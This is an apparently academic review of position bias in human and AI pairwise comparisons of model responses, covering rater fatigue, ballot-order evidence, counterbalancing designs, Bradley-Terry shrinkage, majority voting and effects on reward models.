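For comparison, Ai and colleagues gave the LLMAdBench pairs to eight AI judges released in 2025 and 2026. The judges chose the left version in 35% to 59% of decided overall preferences, depending on the model and whether the ads had labels. This range corresponds to a D of roughly −29 to 18 points.

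## Does the bias grow with fatigue and low effort?

Each first-pick share in the previous section describes a whole dataset, so it can't show whether annotators favored one position more at the end of a shift than at the start. This seems plausible, since a tired or bored person is more likely to skim and click. Elections provide some evidence for it, but studies of long choice surveys often find little fatigue. No published study of people comparing AI responses appears to have measured position bias over a session.

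### Mixing low-effort choices with careful ones

A low-effort choice is one that a rater makes without properly reading or comparing the two responses. Suppose that a fraction c of all choices are low-effort, and that a fraction h of those go to the first position. If the other choices are free of position bias and both orders are equally common, the first-pick share is:

(1 − c) × 0.5 + c × h = 0.5 + c(h − 0.5)

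| Low-effort choices (c) | Share if h = 0.8 | Share if h = 0.5 | Share if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | 50% | 49% |
| 10% | 53% | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% | 46% |

If low-effort raters pick the same position 80% of the time and other raters have no position bias, raising the share of low-effort raters from 5% to 20% widens the gap between the two positions' selection rates from 3 percentage points to 12. If low-effort raters click at random, the gap stays at zero however many of them there are.

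Low effort can also reduce the overall bias. Suppose careful raters choose the first response 47% of the time, a slight lean toward the second, while low-effort raters choose the first 80% of the time. As c, the proportion of low-effort choices, rises from zero, the overall first-pick share reaches 50% at about c = 9% and 53.6% at c = 20%. At 9%, the two opposite biases cancel, so a researcher who checked only the overall share would detect neither.

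We can't determine c and h separately from the first-pick share. If careful choices are unbiased, a share of 56% could mean that 20% of choices are low-effort (c) and 80% of those go to the first position (h), or that 12% are low-effort and all of those go to the first position. c must be at least twice the share's distance from 50%, so here it is at least 12%.

### Fatigue in people who still read both responses

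A tired rater might read both responses in full and still show a stronger position bias. For example, they might remember less of the first response by the time they finish the second. That would change the weights in Hellström's model, and it could also produce a first-pick share of 56%.

Pairs with an obvious winner can help distinguish the two kinds of fatigue. The table compares a case where 20% of choices are low-effort (h = 0.8) with one where an order term (g = 0.24) affects every choice. In the pair with an obvious winner, a rested and careful rater would pick the better response 95% of the time.

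| | 20% low-effort choices | Order term of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| D for an evenly matched pair | 12 points | 12 points |
| D for a one-sided pair | 12 points | 2 points |
| Better response's win rate in the one-sided pair | 86% | 95% |

Someone who hasn't read the responses can't notice that one is terrible, so low effort creates the same D in both pairs. A careful rater's lean toward one position mostly matters when the choice is close. Attention checks and shorter shifts might reduce low-effort choices, but a check with an obvious answer would rarely catch a careful rater whose lean has grown.

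### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that people who face a demanding question often satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough. He expected satisficing to be more common when a question is hard or when people have little ability or motivation to answer it well.

This could favor the first option on a written list because people tend to look for reasons to choose an option before reasons to reject it. *Order effects of ballot position without information-induced confirmatory bias* (Johnson and Miles, 2011) summarizes the argument that people think of more points in favor of the early candidates and, by the time they reach the later ones, may already have an acceptable choice or be tired of thinking. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last ones are fresher in memory, so the theory predicts an advantage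 for them instead.

Johnson and Miles tested what happens when people have no information from which to build such arguments. More than 700 people took part in an experimental election in which every candidate appeared equally often in each position. Instead of the usual advantage for the first position, Johnson and Miles found a habit that "prejudices the first and last parties." Every response in a pairwise comparison is either first or last, so this result doesn't show which one would gain. But it is a reason not to assume that people who guess will choose the first response.

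Satisficing also implies that h depends on the quality of the responses. Suppose a low-effort rater reads the left response, accepts it if it seems good enough, and otherwise clicks the right one without reading it. Then h is 0.9 if 90% of responses seem good enough, and 0.3 if only 30% do. With 20% low-effort choices, D would be 16 points in the first case and −8 in the second. Englund and Hellström's students showed a similar reversal between pleasant and unpleasant words, although nothing suggests that they were making little effort.

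The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Krosnick's work to AI training data and lists randomized presentation order as a way to detect satisficing. Randomizing the order lets researchers measure an order effect, but careful raters can produce one too, so finding one doesn't establish that raters were satisficing.

### Evidence from ballots

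The most direct evidence that fatigue increases order effects comes from *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016). The study uses precinct data from San Diego County between 1992 and 2002, where voters could face the same contest at different points on the ballot. Voters in areas with several extra local races had to make more decisions before reaching a statewide proposition than voters a few miles away.

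Voters were more likely to skip a contest or use a shortcut, such as choosing the first-listed candidate or voting for the status quo, when more decisions came before it on the ballot. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

Neither estimate measures the advantage of the first-listed candidate. The first concerns people who didn't vote in a contest, and the second yes-or-no questions, where the shortcut is to vote "no." Each extra decision also had a small effect, as moving a proposition one place down the ballot reduced its favorable votes by about 0.12%.

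Evidence from Texas is less supportive. The state has drawn the order of its ballot propositions by lottery since 1986, so popular proposals are no more likely to appear early. Across the 240 propositions between then and 2015, the correlation between a proposition's place and its share of "yes" votes was −0.01. This doesn't directly contradict the San Diego result, because the lottery changes a proposition's place within the list, while the extra races in San Diego pushed the whole list down. An effect as small as San Diego's could also be hard to detect with 240 propositions.

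California's local elections offer a better test of low effort than of fatigue. The state orders candidates' names by lottery, and Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, analyzed more than 23,000 of these contests. Being listed first added 1.51 percentage points to a candidate's vote share on average. The gain was close to zero for mayors but reached 4 points for obscure posts such as public finance officer. Firoozi and Carney also used Google searches to measure public interest in each office, and the predicted gain fell from 2.30 points for the least-searched office to −0.22 for the most-searched.

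We would expect this if people rely on order when they don't care enough to find out more. However, voters also know less about obscure offices, so comparing offices can't separate a lack of effort from a lack of knowledge. An annotator who has both responses on the screen isn't short of information in the same way.

The same elections support the idea that people stop at the first acceptable option. In contests with no incumbent, the first-place gain was two to four times larger for candidates whose job title suggested relevant experience, such as a teacher running for the school board. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters scan down the list and choose the first person who looks qualified. On lists of five or more names, the last candidate also gained, about half as much as the first, so even in these elections inattention doesn't always favor the top of the list.

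A voter who is tired of choosing can leave a contest blank, but many annotators have to pick a response. If people who would have skipped a comparison pick the first response instead, fatigue could create more bias in annotation than it does on a ballot. But annotators are paid and their employers can check their work, which could reduce this bias.

### Learning during long surveys

Researchers in health, transport and marketing often run discrete-choice surveys, in which each person makes a series of choices between options such as two train journeys or two cuts of beef. These surveys resemble annotation more closely than ballots do, because people repeat one kind of comparison many times. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, point out that learning and fatigue can change a person's choices from one task to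 the next.

Much of this research found little sign of fatigue. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef buyers, gave each participant 22 choices, about the number at which many analysts would expect fatigue to begin. To justify such a long survey, it cites a review by Hess, Hensher and Daly, who looked for changes in the consistency of people's choices in five earlier studies and found no fatigue effect. It also cites other work that found people learned to make finer distinctions as they went along.

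In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. A statistical model fitted the choices better when it included each choice's position in the survey, but the effect was small. As the survey went on, the nurses became more opposed to losing whole weekends off, while their views on pay and night work stayed about the same. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from fatigue, clearer preferences or strategic answers. A trend like this can occur without any change in how often people choose the left option.

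*Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* recorded where participants looked as they chose between two descriptions of a patient's health. The time they spent on each choice, one sign of effort, did not steadily rise or fall over the session. They looked slightly longer at the description on the left, but this does not show that they chose it more often.

These results count against a large rise in low-effort choices, which would have made people's answers less consistent. But learning could hide such a rise. Suppose careful raters pick the better response 80% of the time early in a session and about 86% of the time later, after some practice. If low-effort choices increase from 5% to 20%, the better response still wins about 78.5% of the time both early and late. With h at 0.8, the first-pick share would rise from 51.5% to 56%. The position effect would quadruple,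 and a researcher who tracked only consistency would miss it.

Researchers studying position bias therefore have to track how often people choose the left option from task to task. Tests of changing consistency or tastes, like those above, don't do this.

### Are less attentive people less reliable?

If fatigue works by reducing attention, inattentive people should show more position bias even at the start of a survey. The nearest published comparison comes from Clayton and colleagues, whose appendix gives agreement rates on repeated pairs separately for people who passed an attention check and those who failed. In a typical check, participants had to choose "somewhat agree" regardless of their opinion.

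| Survey | Same choice, attentive | Same choice, inattentive | People (attentive, inattentive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve published designs, repeated in a second wave | 81% | 69% | 129 and 76 |
| Policies, first pair | 81% | 72% | 478 and 25 |
| Policies, second pair | 79% | 84% | 478 and 25 |
| Policies, third pair | 80% | 84% | 478 and 25 |
| Housing, paid participants | 61% | 57% | 896 and 131 |
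| Candidates, paid participants | 61% | 66% | 288 and 143 |

The 12-point gap in the first row is the clearest sign that attention matters. The inattentive figures for the policy survey come from 25 people, so each has a margin of error of about 14 to 18 points, and the reversals there are weak evidence. The figures for the last two surveys are hard to rely on because their overall agreement rates conflict with a chart in the same appendix.

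Clayton and colleagues also asked people how often they give joking or insincere answers to surveys. Those who said "never" were usually more consistent than everyone else. The gap was 12 percentage points in a survey about candidates' policies (79% versus 67%), but only one point among the volunteers who judged housing (88% versus 87%). Even attentive and sincere people changed their answers fairly often.

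Lower reliability doesn't by itself show position bias. In an invented example, two groups each pick the same response on 69% of repeats with the order swapped, and careful members of both groups are consistent 81% of the time.

- In the first group, 39% of people flip a coin each time. They agree with themselves half the time, and D is zero.
- In the second group, 24% of people click on the left response four times in five. They agree with themselves on only 32% of swapped repeats, and D for the group is about 14 points.

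If the pairs were repeated without swapping the responses, the left-clickers would agree with themselves 68% of the time, and the second group's reliability would rise to about 78%. The second group would then look more reliable than the first despite being more biased. This assumes that careful members have no position bias and are equally consistent on swapped and unswapped repeats.

It would be better to compare D itself in attentive and inattentive people. Clayton and colleagues have released their data, so someone could calculate D for each group from the repeats. In the eight replications, 470 people did not say they were always sincere. Comparing them with the other 2,817 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in D of about 8 points.

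### Annotators of AI responses

Studies of AI annotation include several of the elements needed to test whether the bias grows with fatigue and low effort, but no study combines them. The most promising dataset comes from de Langis and colleagues, who had 300 people each compare ten pairs of AI responses, randomizing both the order of the tasks and the side on which each response appeared. They analyze what people read and how much they agreed with one another, but they don't report whether people's preference for one side changed between the first task and the tenth.

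Their public data could answer that question only if the change is large. With about 1,500 choices in each half of the session, there is an 80% chance of detecting a change in D of roughly 10 points. Ten comparisons may also be too few to tire anyone.

The same study gives one of the few direct measurements of low effort. In 1.9% of trials, people uncovered less than a tenth of the words, and the researchers removed those trials. If those were the only low-effort choices, they could have changed D by at most about 2 points. But this threshold only catches trials where people read almost nothing. Many other participants skipped the later parts of responses, so they made some effort without reading everything carefully.

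Other projects remove more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, for reasons that included missing data, failed attention checks and other unusual behavior. If all of them had been low-effort choices with h at 0.8, keeping them would have raised an unbiased first-pick share to almost 55%. The true effect was probably smaller, because some of the exclusions were unrelated to effort.

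*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes screening on a larger project, the Community Alignment dataset. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests. Annotators worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only after its members had passed at least 85% of the tests. The project also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. In general, failure rates understate low effort because some people pass by luck. If guessers pass a two-option test half the time, a 5% failure rate means that about 10% of answers were guesses.

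Neither project reports which side the excluded people preferred. Those figures would be easy to add and would give a rough estimate of h. Decision times are a less reliable guide, because people who stop reading after the first option, as some of Copilot Arena's users may have done, will decide faster than people who read both, whether or not they are tired.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students for about ten weeks as they labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. The students also became faster, going from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. However, they sped up most between the first and second batches,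 when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their speed had leveled off.

The researchers suspected that two of the students had begun labeling without much thought, because their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, since random labels in the dataset's final proportions would have an average run of about 1.6, and the average would be longer in any batch where one label was especially common.

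Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work. Students who worked at the same time may also have influenced one another early on, which would make the later decline look worse than it was. The study can't measure position bias because the students labeled single tweets, not pairs.

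Run length could be more informative in pairwise data than in the tweet study. If the software assigns sides at random, runs of left or right choices don't depend on the quality or type of the responses. A rater who ignores position will then switch sides as randomly as a coin toss, with an average run of two choices. A rater who chooses the left response 80% of the time will have an average run of about three.

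The theoretical paper *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) predicts changes during a session for a different reason. It proposes that stressful work could make annotators favor more emotionally validating responses. Its model resembles the low-effort mixture. If a fraction f of judgments come from people in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of choosing a response by δ, the overall chance changes by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the change is 3 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no measurements of real annotators.

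Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain why such measurements are rare. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but rater identifiers are less dependable, and records of breaks, workload and time on task are usually missing. With both timestamps and identifiers, an analyst could reconstruct sessions by treating long gaps between judgments as breaks.

### A test within one session

An experiment could directly measure how position bias changes over a session. Suppose 200 raters make 60 judgments each. The software shuffles the pairs separately for each rater, so that later pairs are no harder on average, and randomly assigns the two responses in each pair to sides. A few practice pairs at the start would keep raters from learning the task during the measurements.

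Ten of the 60 judgments would be swapped-order repeats, five in each half of the session, giving 1,000 repeats per half across all raters. Each repeat should come about 12 judgments after the original, so that raters have the same chance to forget it in both halves. If raters choose the same response in 77% of repeats, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change in D. The repeats would also show whether raters became less consistent, which first-pick shares can't show.

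Another six judgments would use pairs with an obvious winner, three in each half. If the better response wins 95% of these in the first half and 86% in the second, low-effort judging has probably increased. If it wins 95% in both halves while D grows for the close pairs, careful raters are probably becoming more biased by position.

Opposite trends could cancel out in the average, just as opposite leans can. An analyst can allow for this by giving each rater i an order term that changes during the session:

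logit P(first wins) = s_first − s_second + g_i + k_i × t

Here t runs from 0 at the first judgment to 1 at the last, g_i is the rater's order term at the start, and k_i is the change in that term by the end. A positive k_i means the rater drifts toward the first position. If the rater initially leaned toward the second position, this drift would at first reduce the bias.

With 30 judgments in each half, chance alone would give one rater's change in D a standard deviation of about 26 points, so individual trends would be too noisy to interpret. But with 200 raters, if the true changes had a standard deviation of about 14 points, the observed changes would probably be noticeably more spread out than chance alone would produce.

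A trend could still come from something other than fatigue, such as growing familiarity with the task. To check, the researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the raters a 15-minute break after the 30th judgment. A trend caused by fatigue should weaken after the break, while the effects of practice should mostly remain. They should also report how many people quit early, because the most tired raters may leave first, which would make the trend look smaller.

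Sixty judgments might take an hour or two, much less than professional annotators work in a week. A company could run a longer version during normal work by placing swapped repeats at the start and end of shifts, and on the first and last days of a project.

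## Does balancing the order cancel the bias?

Few studies of AI responses measure position bias, but many randomize response order to guard against it. Randomizing keeps position from favoring one model over another on average, but raters can still choose by position, and those choices carry no information about quality. Measured differences between models therefore shrink, and a study needs more comparisons to detect them. This effect is tiny for a bias of a few percentage points but large for one like Copilot Arena's.

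### Four ways to handle order

Suppose a company can pay for 1,000 judgments to find out whether model A writes better responses than model B. It has four options:

1. Random order for each judgment. For every prompt, the software flips a virtual coin to decide whether A's response goes first.
2. Exact counterbalancing. The software puts A first for exactly 500 of the 1,000 prompts, then shuffles the list.
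3. Both orders for every pair. The company uses only 500 prompts, and raters judge each pair once in each order. The analyst averages the two results.
4. An order term fitted afterwards. The analyst records which response came first and estimates the order term g together with the models' scores.

The first three are ways of collecting judgments, and the fourth can be added to any of them.

Let f be the fraction of comparisons in which A comes first. A's overall win rate is f·p1 + (1 − f)·p2, which can be rewritten as:

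win rate = (p1 + p2)/2 + (f − ½)D

Random ordering puts each model first half the time on average, so position favors neither model in the long run. But in any single study, one model can come first more often by chance. If A comes first in 530 of 1,000 comparisons, and its win rate is 72 points higher in first position than in second, the imbalance adds 2.2 points to its overall win rate. If the difference between positions is 6 points, the imbalance adds only 0.2.

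Exact counterbalancing removes this luck. For two equally good models, the variance of a single vote is ¼. If q is the first-pick share, q(1 − q) of that variance comes from the raters and D²/4 from the coin flips. When q is 86%, the coin flips cause slightly more than half of the variance. When q is 53%, they cause less than 1%. The usual standard error of 0.5/√n still includes the coin flips, so to get the benefit, the analyst should calculate A's win rate separately for each order and average the two.

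Researchers have to balance the order within each pair of models, so a study of ten models needs 45 even splits, one for each pair. Designs get more complicated when researchers vary several attributes of the options at once. *Optimal design of factorial paired comparison experiments* (Goos and Grossmann, 2011) addresses this case.

Collecting both orders for every pair balances each pair but covers half as many prompts for the same number of judgments. The two judgments of a pair also provide overlapping information, especially if one person makes both. If raters pick the same response 77% of the time after a swap, as in the political surveys, the correlation between the two answers is about 0.54 in an even contest. For ranking the models, 1,000 judgments collected this way then provide only about as much information as 650 independent ones.

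Adding the second order may also change the scores little. In *JEV versus LLMs*, reversing the order changed an AI judge's verdict on about 9% of pairs, compared with 1.4% when the researchers repeated identical requests. But the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

| Procedure | Average advantage from position | Noise from uneven orders | Shrinkage of measured gaps | Main cost |
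|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Removed | Remains | Remains | None |
| Exact counterbalancing | Removed | Removed | Remains | A fixed schedule |
| Both orders for every pair | Removed | Removed | Remains | Half as many prompts |
| Order term | Removed if g is constant | Removed if g is constant | Removed if g is constant | A record of each layout |

### Why measured gaps shrink

Let x be A's lead over B in Bradley-Terry score, and let g be the effect of presentation order. A wins with probability p1 = σ(x + g) when it comes first and p2 = σ(x − g) when it comes second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If each order is used equally often, A's win rate is the average of p1 and p2.

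The slope of the curve σ is p(1 − p), where p is its height at that point. If the models are equally good, p1 is q and p2 is 1 − q, so the slope is q(1 − q) in both orders. A small lead x therefore raises A's average win rate by q(1 − q)x. Without position bias, both probabilities would be 50%, where the slope is ¼, and the same lead would raise the win rate by x/4. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction of the gap that survives:

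shrinkage factor = 4q(1 − q)

Since D for an even pair is 2q − 1, this equals 1 − D². Liu and colleagues derive it in that form for AI judges. The direction of the lean doesn't matter, so a share of 47% shrinks gaps as much as a share of 53%.

For example, a lead of 0.4 would give response A a 60% win rate without position bias. If raters choose the first of two equal responses 86% of the time, A wins about 90% of the time in first position and 20% in second. Its average win rate is 55%, so its margin over 50% falls from 10 points to 5 even though the orders were balanced.

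The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so without an order term it rises by a factor of 1/[4q(1 − q)]². An order term accounts for the part of each choice that position explains, which lowers the variance from ¼ to q(1 − q). The number needed then rises only by a factor of 1/[4q(1 − q)].

| First-pick share | Gap that survives | Comparisons needed, no order term | Comparisons needed, with order term |
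|---|---|---|---|
| 53% or 47% | 99.6% | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |
| 60% or 40% | 96% | 1.09 times | 1.04 times |
| 70% or 30% | 84% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 86% or 14% | 48% | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |

Detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% takes about 785 comparisons if raters ignore position. If they pick the response shown first 86% of the time, it takes about 3,400 comparisons when the analysis has no term for presentation order and about 1,600 when it has one. Showing each response first in exactly half the comparisons and calculating win rates separately for each order also takes about 1,600, but the measured gap is still only half what it would be without position bias.

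Copilot Arena is a clear candidate for this correction. Chi and colleagues logged which model was on top, but fitted their scores with "no intercept term." Their regression predicts whether the top suggestion wins, so an intercept would have captured the effect of order. Leaving it out roughly halves the scores. After correction, the best model's lead over the worst rises from 0.22 to about 0.46, and its expected win rate against it rises from 55% to 61%. Their second analysis adjusted for response time and length, but not for position.

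Liu and colleagues tested the shrinkage formula on 15 AI judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions, then used different questions to measure how strongly the judge responded to quality, with and without an order term. The estimate without the order term, divided by the estimate with it, closely matched 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama-4-Scout appeared almost twice as responsive to quality with the order term. Human raters may follow the logistic curve less closely than these judges do.

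Uneven orders make the loss worse. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, a judge with an order term of 1 sees the better response first only 40% of the time. Leaving out the order term reduces the judge's apparent responsiveness to 53% of its true value, compared with about 79% if the orders were balanced.

Balancing also seems to help AI judges mainly when their bias is strong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models pick a score from a list and varied the order of the options. Scores from balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than scores from a fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and those 8 all involved the most biased judges. The other 4 were inconclusive.

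### When one order term is not enough

In the logistic formula, position and quality both influence every choice, but some raters may choose by position alone. Suppose 72% of choices go to the first response whatever its quality, and the other 28% ignore position. The first-pick share is again 86%, but only 28% of the gap remains, compared with 48% under the formula. An order term would recover only about 58% of the models' true lead. At a first-pick share of 53%, the same kind of mixture shrinks the gap by 6%, which is small but much more than the 0.4% in the table.

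Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose factorBT, a model that gives each worker a probability of judging by quality and a separate tendency to follow position or other irrelevant features the rest of the time. They tested it on 13,856 crowdworker judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. They then added simulated workers who always chose passage A, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. Only factorBT's rankings stayed about as accurate as before.

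That test favored factorBT, because the fake workers behaved exactly as the model assumes. In another test, half of the fake workers always chose the left page of search results and half always chose pages from one search engine. There, a simpler model that gives each worker only a reliability score looked more stable than factorBT. Estimating several settings per worker is also difficult when nobody makes more than 40 judgments, as in the reading study.

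Real raters may well differ in how strongly they favor one position. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Some of that spread could come from chance, differences in taste, or how often annotators chose a tie, which ranged from never to about a quarter of the time. If the differences in position bias are real, a single average order term would correct too much for some annotators and too little for others.

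The order effect can also depend on the model. Arena published Copilot Arena acceptance rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash in both positions. Converting each rate to log-odds and halving the difference between top and bottom gives an approximate order term for each model:

| Model | Log-odds on top | Log-odds at the bottom | Order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.87 | −1.19 | 1.53 |
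| Gemini Flash | 1.73 | −1.92 | 1.83 |

With about 1,100 votes per model in each position, the difference between 1.53 and 1.83 is about 3.5 standard errors. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because Arena picked these two models to illustrate the contrast and many votes came from the same users.

With a single order term of 1.68, midway between the two, each of the four predicted acceptance rates would be off by about two percentage points. But averaging the top and bottom positions nearly cancels these errors, so the models' ranking in balanced data would hardly change.

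Unbalanced data would not provide this protection. If Sonnet had always appeared on top, subtracting 1.68 from its log-odds would put it 0.20 ahead of its average opponent. If it had always appeared at the bottom, adding 1.68 would put it 0.49 ahead. It is therefore useful to add an order term when the orders are balanced, but risky to rely on one instead of balancing them. With enough data, an analyst can also score each model separately in first and second position, as in the extension Butler and Whelan describe.

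### Several raters who see the same order

Many projects ask several people to judge each pair and take a majority vote. This reduces random errors, because one person's mistake is unlikely to match another's. But if all the raters see the responses in the same order, voting doesn't reduce a position bias they share.

Suppose each of three raters has a 53% chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses. The first response wins the vote if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

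q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.149 + 0.396 = 0.545

The majority therefore picks the first response 54.5% of the time, rising to about 55.6% with five raters and about 73% with 101. Voting amplifies the effect of a small quality difference in the same way, so it doesn't make position more important relative to quality. It does make the result look more certain without removing the bias.

This also affects how to read published figures. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues combined three annotations per task, and the first response won 46.7% of decided tasks. If position caused the shortfall from 50%, and the labels were simple majority votes on evenly matched pairs, individual annotators would have chosen the first response about 47.8% of the time.

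The solution is to vary the order between raters as well as between pairs. With an even number of raters, half can see each order. With three, two see one order and one sees the other, so there is still a 51.5% chance that the majority picks the response that two raters saw first. Alternating which order the extra rater sees cancels this remaining bias across pairs.

*DARC* (2026) uses five annotators per item and randomizes the order for each annotator and each comparison. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI-written answers with real users' answers, randomizes the order "at the item level." If that means everyone judging an item sees the answers in the same order, neither source benefits on average, but the order can still affect the label on any one item.

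Requiring more agreement does not solve the problem. If three raters see two equally good responses in the same order and each picks the first 53% of the time, their unanimous votes will favor the first response 59% of the time. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on images, collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair and trained only on pairs with over 95% agreement. If nine raters with the same 53% lean saw equally good images in the same order, their unanimous votes would favor the first image 75% of the time. But they would be unanimous on only about 0.4% of such pairs, so a filter this strict mostly avoids the bias by discarding close cases.

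### Keeping only pairs that get the same verdict in both orders

A researcher who has collected judgments in both orders could keep only the pairs in which the same response wins both times. This would exclude every judgment from a rater who always chooses the left response.

If the two judgments are independent, A wins both with probability p1·p2, and B wins both with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The log-odds that A is the winner of a pair that survives the filter are the sum of its log-odds in the two orders:

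(x + g) + (x − g) = 2x

The order term cancels, but the filter doubles A's lead, which exaggerates the gap between the models. The next table shows the effect for pairs with smaller and larger gaps.

| A's true lead | A's win rate without position bias | Pairs kept at a 53% first-pick share | Pairs kept at an 86% first-pick share | A's win rate among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 24% | 50% |
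| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 26% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 33% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 54% | 98% |

A filter based on agreement removes more of the close pairs, which researchers often need most when they compare two strong models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones, so such a filter would have made the dataset look more clear-cut than the participants' opinions were.

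Filtering produces more accurate labels. If disagreements come from response errors, 77% agreement implies that about 13% of single judgments are wrong. Both judgments of a pair are rarely wrong, so only about 2% of the remaining labels would be wrong. But 1,000 judgments would produce only 385 labeled pairs, compared with 1,000 if each pair were judged once. That could be worthwhile for a small test set where each label has to be reliable. For ranking models, the larger set contains more information.

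Counting each conflict as half a win for both responses keeps the pairs that deletion would discard. *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026) does this with an AI evaluator of generated video and sound, whose verdicts conflicted across the two orders on 39% of pairs for one question and 37% for another.

Deleting conflicts and counting them as half-wins give the same evidence about which model is ahead, because a conflict favors neither model. But the win rates differ. With a lead of 0.4 and a first-pick share of 53%, A wins 60% of the time if conflicts count as half-wins and 69% if the researcher deletes them. Anyone who reports the second figure should also report how many pairs they deleted.

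Removing whole raters involves the same trade-off. Bugakova and colleagues object to discarding everyone who shows a position bias, because some people follow position only when they are tired or confused, and their other judgments are still useful. The stricter test in *SIPO* flags only people who almost always choose one side. Removing them loses less useful data, because their answers contain little information about quality.

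### Spending a fixed labeling budget

A company that can pay for 2,200 judgments to compare two models should start with a pilot of about 200. That is too few to detect a small order bias, but if raters picked the first response 70% of the time, the result would be more than five standard errors from 50%. If the pilot shows a bias that large, it makes sense to change the interface before collecting more data, for example by adding a tie button or making the keys for both responses equally easy to press. An order term can correct the scores later, but if raters pick the first response 86% of the time, the study would still need twice as many judgments.

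For the main study, the company could hire 50 raters to make 40 judgments each. Each rater could judge 38 pairs from new prompts, with model A first in 19 of them, in an order shuffled separately for that rater. For the other two judgments, the rater would see pairs from earlier in the session again, with the responses in the opposite order. This gives a total of 1,900 new pairs and 100 repeats. The repeats estimate the agreement rate to within about 8 points, and using them instead of new pairs widens the margin of error on the models' win rates by less than 3%. Because the orders are balanced, the new pairs also measure D to within about 4.5 points without extra judgments, if ties are rare and raters have similar leans.

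Ai and colleagues do part of this in LLMAdBench, including shuffling the tasks for each participant. They also replace judgments that fail attention checks, which helps keep a design balanced as long as each replacement uses the same layout as the original.

The analyst should then fit the Bradley-Terry model with and without an order term and publish both results. If the first-pick share is between 45% and 55%, the logistic formula implies the gaps will differ by about 1% or less between the two fits. A larger change, or very different order terms for different models or raters, would be a reason to report win rates separately for each position. These checks require saving the rater and the original layout with every judgment, including ties and conflicts.

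A public voting site can rarely show the same pair of responses twice, but it can balance the order within each pair of models and fit an order term. If the first model column in LMArena's published example always holds the model on the left, LMArena could fit that term without collecting new data.

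## What does position bias do to models trained on the comparisons?

A company that trains a reward model on human comparisons also trains it on the raters' position bias. The effect depends on whether the model processes responses one at a time or in pairs, and on whether the company balanced their order when it collected the comparisons.

### Reward models that score one response

A standard reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. *GRAM* (2025) contrasts this design with models that take a pair of responses and pick the better one. A one-response model can't learn to favor a side, because position isn't part of its input. It gives the wine-stain answer X the same score wherever X appeared on the raters' screens.

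Position bias still affects the labels when the order is balanced, but it helps each response in a pair equally often, so it acts as label noise. This noise shrinks the gaps between the model's scores by less than half a percent when people pick the first response 53% of the time, and by about half when they pick it 86% of the time.

Smaller score gaps do little harm by themselves. Halving every score doesn't change which response scores highest. When developers use the scores to train another model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so developers can adjust the penalty to compensate. The bigger problem is that learning the same preferences takes more comparisons. The gaps could also shrink unevenly. If raters relied on position mainly for long coding answers, the gaps would shrink most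 for code, and training might improve code less than other writing.

Wang and colleagues trained some one-response models on HelpSteer2-Preference with a formula that weights "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better." They wanted to use the strength of each preference, but the formula also reduces the influence of slight preferences, which account for most of the dataset's lean toward Response 2. These models scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, compared with 91.5 for models trained with equal weights. The reduced influence of position may have contributed to the higher score, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

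### Reward models that read both responses

A pair-reading model receives one response before the other, so it can learn a rule such as "when in doubt, choose Response 2." Suppose raters choose Response 2 in 53.3% of evenly matched pairs, as they may have in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the training data keep the original order. When the model can't tell two responses apart, it should predict a 53.3% chance that Response 2 wins. If the developer always takes the more likely answer, the model chooses Response 2 in every such pair, and D goes from about −7 points for the raters to −100 points for the model.

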